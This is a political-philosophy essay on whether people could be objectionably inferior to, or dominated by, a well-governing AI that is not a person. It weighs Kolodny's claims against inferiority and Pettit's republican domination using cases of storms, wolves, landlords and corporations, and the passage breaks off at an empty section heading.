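# Whether humans can suffer objectionable inferiority to an AI that is not a person

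## What claims against inferiority are and to whom they apply

Social egalitarians hold that it is bad for some people to stand above others in rank, apart from the poverty or cruelty that low rank usually brings. The philosopher Niko Kolodny develops this view in *The Pecking Order* (2023). He argues that every person has a claim against inferiority, which is a moral claim not to stand beneath another natural person in a social hierarchy. A natural person is an individual person, as opposed to a collective such as a state or company.

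Suppose that an AI which is not a person governed people well, making the rules they follow, settling their disputes, and ensuring that everyone gets a fair share of what there is. Would they be inferior to it in a way they could object to? Unlike a storm, such an AI could have goals and pursue them competently, but it would not be a person, so it isn't obviously a master either. Read literally, Kolodny's theory implies that they would not be, because it counts only natural persons as possible superiors. How far we should rely on this answer depends on why the theory has this restriction.

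### Three kinds of claim

In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, Kolodny contrasts claims against inferiority with two more familiar kinds of claim. Claims to improvement are claims to other people's help in leading a fulfilling life, for instance through clean water, schooling or protection from violence, where this would not burden the helpers too much or be unfair to somebody else. The interest behind such a claim is not comparative. A thirsty person needs water, and how much the neighbours have matters only when there isn't enough to go round. Claims against invasion are constraints on what others may do to a person's body, and perhaps to their property, and they hold even when breaking them would do more good.

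Together these cover most of what political philosophers appeal to, but Kolodny contends that they cannot account for some ordinary complaints. In a case he calls Car Wash, a boss has good enough business reasons to fire an employee and good enough reasons to keep him, so either decision would be fine. The boss tells the employee that he will lose the job unless he washes the boss's car. This seems plainly wrong, but it is hard to say why. The boss has not touched the employee's body or property. Nor has he left the employee with worse options than the employee was entitled to, since the boss could have fired him outright and has instead given him a way to stay.

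Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, is not persuaded. To her the case looks more like a mugging, because the employee could keep his job without washing a car before the boss spoke, but not afterwards. She and Kolodny use different baselines. Icardi compares the employee's options with the ones he had a moment earlier, while Kolodny compares them with the ones he had a right to. If the boss was free to fire him, those did not include keeping the job.

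Favoritism, another case from the workplace paper, avoids this difficulty. A boss has up to four hours of overtime to allocate, business reasons don't settle who should get it, and two workers, alike in every relevant way, both want it. If the boss gives one worker two hours and the other none, for no reason, the second worker seems to have a complaint that she would not have had if nobody had got any. An interest in improvement cannot explain this, because the uneven allocation leaves one worker better off and the other no worse off than if nobody had got any. Arbitrary kindness is not wrong in general, since a driver who picks up one hitchhiker does not owe a lift to the next. But the boss, unlike the driver, has lasting power over both people. On Kolodny's account, the worker who misses out is objecting to being subjected to a superior who uses that power as he likes.

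In a short summary also titled *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2024) says that the book repeats this pattern of argument. He starts with a familiar idea, such as that officials should not be corrupt, that discrimination is wrong or that people are entitled to an equal say. He observes that fair distribution and natural rights do not explain the idea, and conjectures that an objection to hierarchy does. The central case is the state. Wilson (2024), in a review of the book, describes a thought experiment in which even an ideal state, which met everybody's claims to improvement and used force only where justified, would still seem to owe its subjects a justification. Kolodny's explanation is that the people who run the state have enormous power over everyone else. An AI that ruled well would resemble this ideal state without the people who run it.

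### What rank consists of

Kolodny breaks rank down into power, authority and regard. One person is another's superior in power if she can affect him more than he can affect her, whether by hurting him, withholding goods from him or shaping the surroundings in which he lives. A person has authority, in his sense, when others generally do what she commands, whether or not she has any right to command them. Regard consists of the favourable responses a person draws from others, such as respect, courtesy and willingness to serve her interests.

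Differences in regard count towards inferiority only if they are unmerited. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, a set of replies to critics, gives an example in which only regard is at issue. The announced legal punishments for assaults on white people are harsher and more condemnatory than those for assaults on Black people, but the two deter equally well. Nobody is safer or more powerful than anybody else. The law still expresses a difference in status, and Kolodny thinks Black citizens could object to it.

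Power can also place one person above another when one has more power than the other but neither has power over the other. Kolodny imagines a society without taxis, in which drivers sometimes give lifts to hitchhikers, but only to white ones. Refusing a lift does not interfere with anyone's choices, and a white hitchhiker has no power over a Black one. But the white hitchhiker has more power than the Black one to get third parties to do things.

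The extreme cases of inferiority, bondage and caste, correspond roughly to these two forms. A slave has a master, a particular person who can treat him more or less as he pleases. A member of a low caste may have no master, but each member of the higher caste counts as her superior because each has more power, authority or regard in their society than she does. A governing AI would have the first kind of advantage over each citizen. It would also have an overwhelming advantage of the second kind, if that is measured only by its effects on everyone else.

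### Why a boss is not a master

Most inequalities of power and authority are nothing like slavery, and people accept them without much regret. For example, flight attendants tell passengers to sit down, and teachers set homework. Kolodny explains this with tempering factors, which are features of a relationship that make an inequality less objectionable or not objectionable at all. These factors make the inferiority itself less of an evil, rather than compensating for it as good wages might compensate for dull work. The relationship between employer and employee is a good test because an ordinary job has some of these factors and lacks others.

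| Tempering factor | What it requires | In an ordinary job |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic character | The inequality arises only in chance, one-off encounters | Absent, since employment is an ongoing relationship |
| Limited context | It holds only at certain times and places | Present if the boss can give orders only during working hours |
| Limited content | The superior can command or do only certain things | Present if the boss can order only work tasks and fire only for cause; missing from most at-will employment in the United States |
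| Escapability | The inferior can leave easily and cheaply | Partial, and dependent on welfare, retraining and other jobs |
| Non-finality | A higher decision, made on more equal terms, can override the superior's | Present where a democratic state regulates the firm |
| Egalitarian relationship | The two people are equals in some other recognised role | Present, since both are citizens once the shift ends |
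| Impersonal justification | The superior position exists for reasons that give no extra weight to its holder's own interests | Present if having a boss makes production more efficient, on terms fair to everyone |
| Least discretion | The holder uses no more discretion than those reasons call for | Depends on the boss |
| Equal influence | Everyone subject to the power has the same opportunity to influence its use | Absent from most firms |

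Defenders of the labour market tend to appeal to escapability, and Kolodny gives it real weight, since someone who could leave a slave contract at any moment would hardly be a slave. But he has two doubts about how much escapability helps in the case of work. First, if all firms are alike, a worker can escape a particular boss but still has to have some boss, as Marxists have long pointed out. Second, workers usually lose something by leaving, because skills specific to one firm lose their value elsewhere and employers often pay more than the worker's alternatives would.

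The last three rows of the table separate the office from the person who holds it, whereas the others reduce the boss's power. Kolodny takes his account of why firms have bosses from the economist Ronald Coase and his successors. On this account, negotiating a complete contract for every task would be too costly, so workers agree to follow directions within limits. This rationale doesn't cover a boss who promotes his nephew over a better candidate, because his family feeling is no part of the case for having bosses. The boss in Car Wash breaks the rule of least discretion, because he could run the firm just as well without asking for a clean car. So does the boss in Favoritism, who had no need to treat two identical cases differently. When a boss keeps to these limits, the worker is subject to an office that serves general reasons, and much less to the person who holds it.

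It is harder to say how equal influence applies to the firm. It would mean workplace democracy, which few people think is required in the way political democracy is. One could say that the firm's other tempering factors make it unnecessary. Kolodny finds this not entirely satisfying, partly because it does not explain why those factors should remove the need for democracy in particular, and partly because a boss's authority is in some ways more intrusive than a legislature's. For example, a dispatcher tells drivers where to go and when to arrive, while traffic law lets them go where they like.

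### The restriction to natural persons

The theory places three conditions on relations of inferiority. The parties must have a genuine relationship, which according to Icardi means that they either interact or belong to a common society. The relationship must rank one above the other. And both must be natural persons. This last condition rules out storms and other forces of nature, as well as states and companies. Kolodny thinks it would be a category mistake to rank a state or company above or below a human being.

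Kolodny has since repeated this view. Alexandratos (2025), in *Anthropologies of Social Life and The Critique of Relations of Inferiority*, objected that Kolodny's book tacitly assumes an individualistic picture of human beings. In reply, Kolodny was willing to suppose that collectives might have some claims on their own behalf, but not claims against inferiority, "since only natural individuals can stand in relations of inferiority and superiority". In support, he adds only that this seems plausible in itself and that Alexandratos does not appear to disagree.

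A governing AI would meet the first condition if dealing with people every day is enough for a genuine relationship. It would also seem to meet the second, at least on the surface, because people would obey it and it would not obey them. If it fails any of the conditions, it is the third.

The third condition does not follow from the attitudes or actions that Kolodny requires for superiority, at least as Pettit (2026) reads him in *Domination and Subordination*. On this reading, greater power amounts to superiority only if the stronger party exercises it, the stronger party endorses it (by welcoming it, say, or by accepting gifts meant to placate her), or the weaker party submits, out of fear or with gratitude for mild treatment. Perhaps only a person can welcome having greater power, but any one of the three is enough. A machine with no inner life could exercise power, and people could fear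 it or feel grateful to it, so this requirement does not by itself exclude an AI.

The restriction still allows complaints about inferiority to the humans behind a machine. Kolodny notes that when a family collectively owns a slave, the slave is inferior to each member of the family, even though he cannot be inferior to the family as such. The same reasoning would apply to the people who own, design, deploy or can overrule an AI. A principle Kolodny calls Supersession similarly traces subjection up a chain of command. The case of an AI that governs well is therefore hardest when no human is above it in that chain.

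### The rival complaint: domination

Philip Pettit, a contemporary defender of the republican tradition in political theory, would instead describe the trouble with a powerful ruler as domination. On his view, a person suffers domination when another agent has an uncontrolled power to interfere in her choices by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or deceiving her about it, even if the agent never uses that power. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. He says she has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks by the employer's permission.

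Not every such power would justify a revolution. Pettit cares most about security in the basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as speaking, associating, moving house and making contracts. He judges how much security is enough by what he calls the eyeball test. People have enough when they can look one another in the eye without anyone's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference.

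The important difference for a ruling AI is that any agent can dominate, including a collective one. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about its goals across a range of circumstances, guided by its representations of them. This definition does not require personhood, and a capable AI would seem to satisfy it. Pettit adds that a dominating agent must be aware of its power, so the AI would need at least to represent what it could do to people. If it did, it would dominate them even if it ruled well. Someone who objects to benevolent AI rule because nobody could stop the AI if it changed course is making Pettit's complaint, and need not decide whether the AI is a superior.

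Kolodny thinks republicans conflate a concern about interference, which any agent can cause, with a concern about rank, which only persons can have over one another. *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* points out that the stock republican examples are nearly all pairs of individuals in an established hierarchy, such as priest and seminarian or warden and inmate. Kolodny also reads the eyeball test as a test of equal standing rather than of safety from power, since boxers look each other in the eye before a fight. He also objects that domination would be inescapable on the republican view, because everyone else could always gang up on you. Pettit replies that a merely possible gang is not yet an agent with power over anybody. That reply seems right about possible gangs, but it would not help the subjects of a ruling AI, because that agent already exists.

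### What the claim protects

Kolodny's answer about AI depends, then, on a restriction that he states more than he defends. The natural place to look for a defence is in whatever makes inferiority bad, but Daniel Sharp, a philosopher at LMU Munich, found very little there. In *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, Sharp (2023) observes that claims to improvement rest on a person's interest in leading a flourishing life. Kolodny names no corresponding interest for claims against inferiority. Sharp also finds the structure of these claims surprisingly intricate for something basic. He asks why being subject to a person's power and getting less courtesy than one's neighbours should belong to a single category, and why the same tempering factors should answer both.

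Kolodny holds that noninferiority is a freestanding value, which nothing else explains, and his case for it is cumulative. He asks readers who doubt it after one chapter to consider how many other convictions it explains. Wilson likewise says that Kolodny's book does more to show that people already care about inequality than to explain directly what is so bad about it. This is a respectable way to argue, since every justification stops somewhere, and Sharp concedes that he does not know what a deeper one would look like. He suggests that it might appeal to the damage that hierarchies do to agency and flourishing, or to the respect that agents are owed, but notes that Kolodny doubts such reductions succeed.

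Those two possibilities have opposite implications for AI. If inferiority is bad because it leaves people timid, servile or unable to run their own lives, then a restriction to persons looks arbitrary, since life under a machine might do all of that. The restriction makes sense if inferiority is bad because it denies a person the respect that one moral equal owes another. An AI without moral status, meaning one whose interests do not count for their own sake, is nobody's moral equal, so it has no such respect to withhold. Pettit hints at a third explanation when he quotes Kolodny as tracing our distaste for subordination to "the natural-historical legacy of pecking order in other social animals". That may well explain why people mind being beneath one another, but it does not settle whether they would be right to mind being beneath a machine, or whether old instincts would distinguish a machine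 from a person.

The restriction does serve a purpose in the theory. Impersonal justification, least discretion and equal influence all help by making people subject to an office or the People as a whole rather than to a person, and this helps only if nobody can be inferior to an office or to the People. Without some such limit, democracy would merely replace one superior with another. But that is a reason to exclude offices and collectives, and it leaves open whether to exclude a single artificial agent that holds power in its own right. The convictions in Kolodny's cumulative case give little guidance on that question, because people formed them under human bosses and officials.

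## Subjection to storms, wolves and other natural forces

Kolodny holds that people can be objectionably inferior only to other natural persons. This rules out inferiority to the weather as well as to offices and states, and hardly anyone disagrees with him about the weather. Sailors and hill farmers are subject to forces they cannot influence, but few would say this gives them a low rank. If living under an AI were like being subject to the weather, Kolodny's restriction would need no further defence.

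To test the comparison, suppose a villager has to stay in her house for a month. In one case, a blizzard keeps her in. In another, a wolf pack has settled within sight of her door. In a third, her landlord has ordered her to stay inside and will evict her if she disobeys, which in midwinter would be about as dangerous as the snow or the wolves. In all three cases, she misses the same market days, work and visits to her sister.

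### What each confinement adds

The blizzard may already give the villager a complaint, though not against the blizzard. Kolodny measures improvement against how things could have been rather than how they were. So she may have a claim on a council that could have kept the road open, if this would not have cost too much or been unfair to somebody else. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, he calls a worker's complaint "bossless" if a worker without a boss could have it too. For example, a boss may order dangerous work, but self-employed workers may face the same danger because anyone who takes more care loses business to the others. Kolodny argues that the self-employed can still complain to the state, which could impose safety standards on them all. He adds that a boss under the same competitive pressure may be no more able than they are to make the work safe. The villager's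 complaint about the road is bossless, and she would have much the same complaint if the council had failed to deal with the wolves.

Unlike a natural force, the landlord is a person who should not have kept her in. That difference is serious, but it doesn't yet give her a complaint about rank, because the trouble might simply be that he took away options she was entitled to. To isolate rank, suppose that she was not entitled to them. There is sickness in the valley, there are good enough reasons both for keeping households indoors and for letting them out, and the village has left the decision to the landlord. He keeps her in because she did not bow to him in the lane. She still has a complaint, even though a fair decision might also have kept her in for the month. Kolodny could explain it as he explains the complaint of the employee whose boss wants his car washed. The landlord has lasting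 power over her, and he has used it for a reason unconnected with the purposes that could justify it.

A blizzard is at least as arbitrary as a landlord. It buries one house and spares the next for no defensible reason, yet the people in the buried house do not resent it. So a tenant's objection to her landlord cannot simply be that he is arbitrary. Kolodny can explain the difference. In republican examples, he notes, the dominator typically leaves his victim alone only out of whim, mood or liking. Republicans take this to show that he might have done otherwise, and they object to that possibility. Kolodny objects to what the dominator is actually doing, which is deciding for reasons that should have no bearing on how he uses his position. A blizzard does not decide anything, so this objection does not apply to it.

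### Four differences between a blizzard and a landlord

Kolodny argues that nobody can be inferior to a storm. Inferiority involves a ranking, but a person and a force of nature belong to entirely different moral categories, so it makes no sense to ask which has the higher status. He claims only that this "partly explains" the restriction of inferiority to natural persons.

Kolodny argues in his replies to critics that a solitary hermit has no master, because having no master is simply the absence of certain relationships between people. This remains true even if the hermit is snowed in from November to March. He may also be badly off, since Kolodny thinks that many of the goods of a fulfilling life depend on other people, but being badly off is different from having a master. Pettit makes the same distinction when he calls republican freedom "independency" on another's will. He avoids the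 word "independence" because it suggests independence of all contingencies, or self-sufficiency. Rousseau had earlier drawn the same contrast, between dependence on things and dependence on men.

The argument depends almost entirely on the premise about moral categories. Without it, the blizzard would be the villager's superior in power, because it can affect her a great deal and she cannot affect it at all. There are at least four possible explanations of why the blizzard belongs in a different category from the landlord.

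One possible reason that a blizzard does not dominate people is that it has no will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) attributes a view of this kind to neorepublicans, a group of present-day theorists of domination that includes Pettit. They hold that only agents can dominate, and that an agent must be generally able to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. On this view, weather and disease dominate people only metaphorically.

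Or perhaps what matters is that she has no relationship with the blizzard. Kolodny requires an ongoing relation, and a blizzard passes. But a fisherman deals with the same sea all his life. One could reply that he faces a series of separate storms, none of which lasts. Kolodny, however, suggests relaxing the requirement for restaurant servers who live on tips and depend on customers they may never see again. He proposes that a server could be inferior to each customer in turn, for as long as that customer occupies a position of power that is always there. The fisherman likewise faces one storm after another. If he has no relationship with them, the reason must be that storms don't belong to any society, not that they don't last.

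A third answer, Kolodny's own, is that the blizzard has no standing comparable to hers. The remaining answer is that the blizzard owes her nothing and therefore cannot wrong her. This is true, but it explains less than it seems to. Bossless complaints show that people can object to a condition even when nothing that produced it owed them anything, so long as somebody else could have changed it. A superior also does not have to be capable of owing anything. Subjects who bow to an infant king are beneath him at least in regard, although regents hold the power and he is too young to have duties. He is also too young to have any plans for his subjects, so superiority in regard does not seem to require much of a will either.

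### Whether a wolf can dominate

A storm lacks all four things, so it is a poor guide to which of them matters. Wolves are a more useful case because they pursue goals but are not persons. The villager may well fear them more than the snow, since they can notice when she goes for firewood and wait by the woodshed. Yet they do not seem to lower her standing. If storms failed to be superiors only because they lack a will, then wolves, which have one, should lower it.

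Most people think that a wolf's suffering counts for something. If they are right, wolves have some moral status, so a lack of it can't be why they are not the villager's superiors. Having some moral status is therefore not enough to make a powerful creature somebody's superior, and an AI would not become one just because it could suffer. It would presumably need a status like the villager's own.

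This is not a problem for Kolodny, who can say that wolves and people have no rank relative to each other. It is more of a problem for Pettit, who counts any system as an agent if it reliably pursues goals guided by its representations, even if it sometimes fails. He distinguishes two kinds of agent. A plan-making agent can work out what to do in a relatively open range of circumstances, as a local council does when it looks for ways to reduce danger to the public. A plan-taking agent has a ready response for each of a limited number of situations, as a team of lifeguards might have for cramp, riptides and sharp rocks. A wolf is at least a plan-taker. It can also interfere with the villager in Pettit's sense, by attaching a severe penalty to going out.

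The condition that a dominator must be aware of its power might mean that wolves do not dominate her. Pettit argues that someone who does not know she has the means to interfere with another person has material power but not, strictly speaking, a power of interference. He illustrates the condition with a café full of hostile racists. The customers dominate a newcomer as a group if each knows that the others would back him up if he told the newcomer to leave. If each would happily join in but none knows this about the others, there is only a danger that a dominating group will form.

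A wolf seems able to tell which animals it can bring down, so it would meet Pettit's awareness condition if awareness of its own strength were enough. It would probably not meet the condition if it also had to think of the villager as someone with options, some of which it could remove. Pettit's phrase, awareness of a "material power of interference", could support either reading.

Pettit also distinguishes the possibility *that* something will come along and interfere with you from the possibility *for* an existing agent to interfere if it chooses. He thinks that both give you a reason to worry in proportion to their probability, but that an existing agent's power gives you a further reason, however unlikely the agent is to use it. Cases where interference is very unlikely can therefore test whether wolves are more like a landlord or the weather. A republican would still object to a landlord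 who could evict the villager on a whim but almost certainly never will, while a blizzard that will almost certainly never come is not worth minding. If a well-fed pack lives in the woods and will almost certainly never come near her, she seems to have nothing left to object to. The wolves matter to her only as a risk, as the weather does, even though they are agents.

Republicans could accept that wolves dominate people. This would not make domination inescapable, since a good fence would end it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes domination as always a complaint against other people, and one that nobody could address to the dominator would be a strange complaint. Republicans could instead deny that a wolf has a will. In earlier work, Pettit attributed wills only to agents that can cope with an open range of circumstances, which might exclude an animal with a small enough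 repertoire. He has since set that assumption aside, at least in discussing Kolodny, and now allows that the lifeguards would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

A better reply starts from his idea that a dominated person acts by permission. The worker whose employer lets her speak her mind at election time has his permission, but the villager who slips out while the wolves are asleep cannot have theirs, because wolves neither grant permission nor refuse it. She cannot plead with them or promise them anything. She can throw them meat, but this is a precaution, like sandbagging a river, rather than tribute. On this reply, a dominator must be able to treat another person's actions as its own to allow or forbid, and awareness of its own strength is not enough. That would explain why the well-fed pack gives her nothing to object to, and it would rule out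 wolves as dominators without ruling out every non-person.

### Where AI systems fall

The table compares three AI systems with the three original cases, on the assumption that none of the systems is a person and that only a person can have a standing comparable to the villager's.

| What confines the villager | Pursues goals | Aware of its power over her | Can give or refuse permission | Standing comparable with hers | Can owe her something |
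|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blizzard | No | No | No | No | No |
| Wolf pack | Yes | Perhaps of its strength | No | No | No |
| Landlord | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed scoring rule | No | No | Only through the people who apply it | No | No |
| Current AI agent | Yes, within its task | It can be | Yes, if it controls the decision | No | Disputed |
| Superhuman governor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |

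Suppose the valley's council stops the landlord from deciding who must stay in during the sickness and uses a formula instead. The formula adds up points for age, symptoms and distance from the nearest case, and everyone who scores above ten must stay in. It does not pursue health or any other goal, and would produce the same totals even if confinement began to spread the sickness. It is therefore not an agent by Pettit's definition, and the villager could no more be inferior to it than to the snow. She can still criticise it in ways that make no sense for snow, such as saying that it counts the wrong symptoms or leaves out her circumstances, but those complaints should go to the council, which chose the formula and still uses it.

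A current AI agent could do much more with the same job. It could draw up a plan, send messages, check whether the sickness was spreading and change the plan if it was, even in situations nobody had prepared it for. This makes it a plan-making agent within its task. It could also meet the awareness condition, arguably even without having experiences. Pettit's reason for the condition is that nobody can use a power without knowing about it. Such knowledge requires information that guides action, and it is hard to see why it should also require experience. An AI agent that knows which doors it can lock, and locks them according to who is likely to go out, has that information. The villager could also tell it that her sister is ill and ask to leave, and it could say yes or no.

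Such an agent might deal with the villager only briefly, since people often run these systems for a single task and then stop them. Given what Kolodny says about restaurant servers, this brevity matters less than it seems to. If successive runs occupied a lasting position of power over her, the position would still be lasting, however short each run was.

A superhuman governor would have the same features on a much larger scale, for as long as it ruled. It might still resemble the blizzard in lacking standing and duties, but it may not lack duties. Kolodny accepts that corporations can interfere with people in objectionable ways. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, he analyses interference as either invading someone's person or property or leaving her with worse options than she is entitled to from the interfering agent. People are entitled to things from corporations, though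 not from wolves, and if a corporation can owe somebody something, it seems that an AI that can understand and follow rules can too. One could object that a corporation has duties only because it has human members who can make sure it fulfils them. A governor without human members would then owe its subjects nothing, like a wolf.

An AI that is not a person may be like a blizzard in having no standing comparable to the villager's. If she can be inferior only to something with such standing, she is not inferior to the AI. But its rule would still differ from a natural hardship. The length of her confinement would depend on what an agent was trying to achieve and on what she could persuade it to allow, and going out would mean disobeying an order. Confinement by snow has none of these features, and confinement by wolves has only the first. A defender of Kolodny's restriction also can't simply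 rely on people's confidence that storms make no one inferior. Storms lack a will, a place in society and the ability to command as well as standing, so that confidence doesn't show that a lack of standing is enough by itself to rule out inferiority.

### People build AI and do not build storms

Whatever an AI is like, it also differs from a blizzard in that people built it and put it in charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes the weather from social structures such as laws and norms, which people's actions have shaped. It also notes that societies often make natural dangers much worse. If the council had let the road decay, the blizzard's effects on the villager were not wholly natural.

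But something does not become a master just because humans produced it. Suppose the animals outside her door are feral dogs, whose ancestors people bred over thousands of years and which someone carelessly let loose. She is no more beneath the dogs than she would be beneath wolves. If the landlord had released them to keep her indoors, she would be subject to him, and the dogs would be his means of confining her. Many republicans treat social structures similarly. They hold what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the facilitation view, that structures help some people dominate others but do not themselves dominate anyone. Others disagree. The political theorist William Clare Roberts reads Karl Marx as arguing that market forces, which nobody directs, dominate people because producers must make whatever is most profitable or go out of business.

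Kolodny's reply to one objection makes clearer what human origin does add. The objection is that he neglects the shared material and symbolic frameworks in which people deal with one another. He supposes for the sake of argument that these frameworks depend entirely on human attitudes and actions. Some people may then have more opportunity than others to influence the frameworks, and so more power over everyone else. Or everyone may be equally powerless to influence them, but the frameworks may leave some people with more power, authority or unmerited regard than others. He concludes that somebody has a complaint about inferiority in both cases, and the superiors are other people.

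The same reasoning applies to an AI governor. If the councillors can adjust it and the villager cannot, they have power over her that she lacks over them. If nobody can adjust it, but it regularly keeps tenants in and lets landowners out, the landowners have an advantage over her because it leaves them more power. If nobody can adjust it and it treats everyone alike, the fact that humans built it does not make anyone her superior. Living builders who have no more influence over the AI than she has are also subject to it. Builders who died long ago are not plausible superiors either. Kolodny observes that a poor person of a past century need not be subordinate to a rich person of this one, and it would be odd if the living could more easily be subordinate to the dead.

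She might still have a claim to improvement against the builders, similar to her complaint about the road. It would go further, because the builders could have spared her the AI altogether, while the council could only have reduced the harm the blizzard did her. But if the AI governs well, this complaint fails too, because she would have been worse off without it.

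## Rule by a state or corporation that is not a natural person

Unlike a blizzard, states and companies make decisions, give orders, belong to society and have obligations to people. But on Kolodny's view nobody can be inferior to one, because a collective is not a natural person. They are therefore the closest existing comparison for an AI governor, which would also make decisions and give orders without being a person.

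Suppose the landlord sells the valley, including the villager's house, to a company, and its board orders her to stay indoors during the sickness. She is under orders, as she was before the sale. Kolodny would deny that she is inferior to the company, but he would still look for a natural person to whom she is inferior.

### Why a person cannot rank below Indonesia

In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, Kolodny asks what it would mean to be equal, inferior or superior in status to Indonesia, the Roman Catholic Church or Procter and Gamble. He thinks the comparison is a category mistake, like asking what a melody weighs.

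On Kolodny's account, inferiority consists in differences of power, authority and regard, and all three can hold between a person and a company. A company can evict a villager who can do very little to it. It can give her orders that she follows, and people in the nearest town may be readier to do favours for the company than for her. If rank were nothing more than these differences, she would rank below the company.

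So Kolodny has to say that the differences amount to rank only between parties that can have a rank at all. Being ahead in football works the same way. It consists in having scored more goals, but only teams can be ahead. The referee has more authority on the pitch than any player, but he can't be winning because he isn't competing. The rules of football settle who is competing, but Kolodny has no equally clear rule for who can hold a rank. He says that persons and collectives belong to entirely different moral categories, but not which of the differences between them matters. A company is made up of other people, has no experiences, and has interests that arguably count only because people's do. An AI governor might share the last two features but not the first.

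Pettit disagrees with Kolodny about a great deal, but he agrees that a collective cannot be anybody's superior. He offers no further argument for this claim, so the case for it still depends on how convincing Kolodny's three examples are.

### The people behind the robes and badges

If nobody can be inferior to a state, Kolodny's complaint against the state must be about the people who run it. Kolodny writes, in a line Sharp quotes, that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". He does not think the complaint is about force, because he believes people would demand the same justification from a state that never used or threatened force.

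The remedy must therefore change citizens' relation to those people, and Kolodny's principle of Supersession describes how. If A controls how B uses its power over C, then C is subordinate to A, and less so to B. In an ideal democracy, the People control the officials, and every citizen has the same opportunity to influence what the People decide. The chain of command above a citizen therefore ends with people who have no more influence than she does.

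Elections alone would not achieve this. Sharp points out that a bondsman who joins a million others in choosing his next master is still in servitude, and he takes Kolodny to agree. According to Kolodny, the People must be able to determine who holds office, constrain or overrule officials' decisions, and issue directives that officials follow.

By the same reasoning, the villager has superiors. The board decides whether she stays indoors, and the shareholders appoint the board. If the shareholders control the board in all three ways, she is inferior to them. Kolodny's test is whether she can point to someone who had more influence than she did over a decision to which she is subject. She can point to any shareholder, though most may own a tiny stake and have never heard of the valley. It seems strange to call a pensioner with one share her superior. Kolodny could reply that such a slight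 advantage creates very little inferiority, and that if every tenant had the same say in the company as everyone else, she would have nobody to point to.

### Whether collective domination is inescapable

Republicans can say that the company itself dominates its tenants, so they do not need to look for people behind it. On their view, any will can dominate, whether it belongs to a superior, an inferior, or a collective or artificial person. Kolodny calls this "will universality". He accepts that states have wills, since they make decisions and act on them in coordinated and structured ways. But he objects that nobody could ever escape domination by so many possible wills.

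The second premise the argument needs, which Kolodny calls "possibilism", is that a will dominates someone if it could interfere with her, however it is disposed to behave. Even if the law makes a citizen's rights as secure as it can, everyone else, acting together, could still overpower her. If they did, they would form a collective will, and because possibilism requires only that they could, they already dominate her. So does any smaller group large enough to overpower her. A state strong enough to restrain these groups does not solve the problem, because it is another will that could interfere with her.

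Republicans usually answer that the people can keep the state in check. Thomas Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that this answer is self-defeating, because citizens who together are powerful enough to resist their government must also be powerful enough to dominate any one of them.

Pettit replies that a group that might form is not yet an agent with power over anybody. He thinks this is true even if, like the customers in his café, all its members would join in but do not know that the others would. Kolodny objects that such ignorance is hardly an external constraint on the group, and that its members are likely to discover their power. Pettit grants that they may well discover it, but he thinks this shows only that domination is likely to begin, not that it has begun.

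The citizens who check the state are already organised. Pettit describes them as a team with a limited set of ready-made plans. They can elect legislators, challenge officials in court and perhaps amend the constitution, but they have no plan for picking on a particular person. He compares them to drivers, who jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but cannot use those rules to attack cyclists jointly. Kolodny thinks the citizens would not need a plan for targeting someone, because they could stop restraining the state and let it interfere. Pettit answers that a plan for checking the state does not give them a plan for ceasing to check it.

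His answer is more convincing about elections than about constitutional amendments. A majority that can already amend the constitution has a procedure it could use to remove an unpopular minority's protections. Pettit does say that a people might use its democratic plans to replace a constitution, as Americans did in 1787, but he treats this as a power they might come to have. It is harder to say that about an amendment procedure already in force. Some domination by the people may therefore remain, though far less than domination by every imaginable crowd.

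Even if Kolodny is right that republicans make domination inescapable, that conclusion depends on both premises. Someone could give up possibilism about groups that do not exist and still hold that existing companies, states and artificial agents dominate people. The objection therefore gives no reason to think that only persons can dominate, and does not bear on whether only persons can be superiors.

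### Norms with nobody in charge

Icardi thinks Kolodny's requirement of a superior individual is too strict. She draws on the political philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, who discusses a mugger with a gun in a park. He could shoot anybody there, but it seems wrong to say that he dominates them all. Gädeke thinks that whether he dominates his victim depends on the surrounding society. If his power comes from catching someone alone, and would vanish as soon as a passer-by turned up, it is opportunistic. If he is a man attacking a woman in a society whose norms give men power over women, his power is robust, and only robust power amounts to domination.

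Those norms affect women even when no man is present. Gädeke calls this systemic domination, and distinguishes it from the interpersonal kind that a slave suffers from a master. A woman who avoids depending on any particular man still has to live with norms she can't change. Icardi's own example is an unemployed person in a capitalist society. No employer gives her orders, yet she seems to rank low in a hierarchy and to have a complaint about it. Icardi doubts that Kolodny can account for this complaint, because Kolodny says that one person can have greater power over another only if they interact.

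Kolodny replies that his theory already covers such cases. He thinks systemic domination, as far as he understands it, is the same kind of inequality as caste, or as the inequality between hitchhikers in his example of a society without taxis. In that society, some people have more power than others but no power over them.

He also argues that "domination" is the wrong word, since it is hard to find anyone in these cases who dominates. By Gädeke's own account, the many people who keep sexist norms going in their daily lives are only peripheral agents. The people the norms favour may have no way of affecting the woman. Kolodny suggests that they might be a dominant group without dominating anyone.

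This seems to answer Icardi, because someone ends up with an advantage in each of her cases, and she herself says that structures which disempower some people also empower others. Kolodny can say that an unemployed woman's neighbour with a job is her superior, odd as that may sound, without saying that the neighbour did anything wrong or that she should complain to him. She could complain to the state, which could change the arrangement.

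Neither theory applies as easily to a system that disempowers everyone equally. Kolodny observes that systemic domination cannot just mean living under norms one doesn't control, because then everybody would suffer it. Gädeke argues that male visitors to the park don't suffer it, because the norms empower them. On Kolodny's theory, if a ruler kept all its subjects equally powerless and answered to none of them, they could complain of inferiority only if the ruler itself could be their superior.

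### An AI as a state without members

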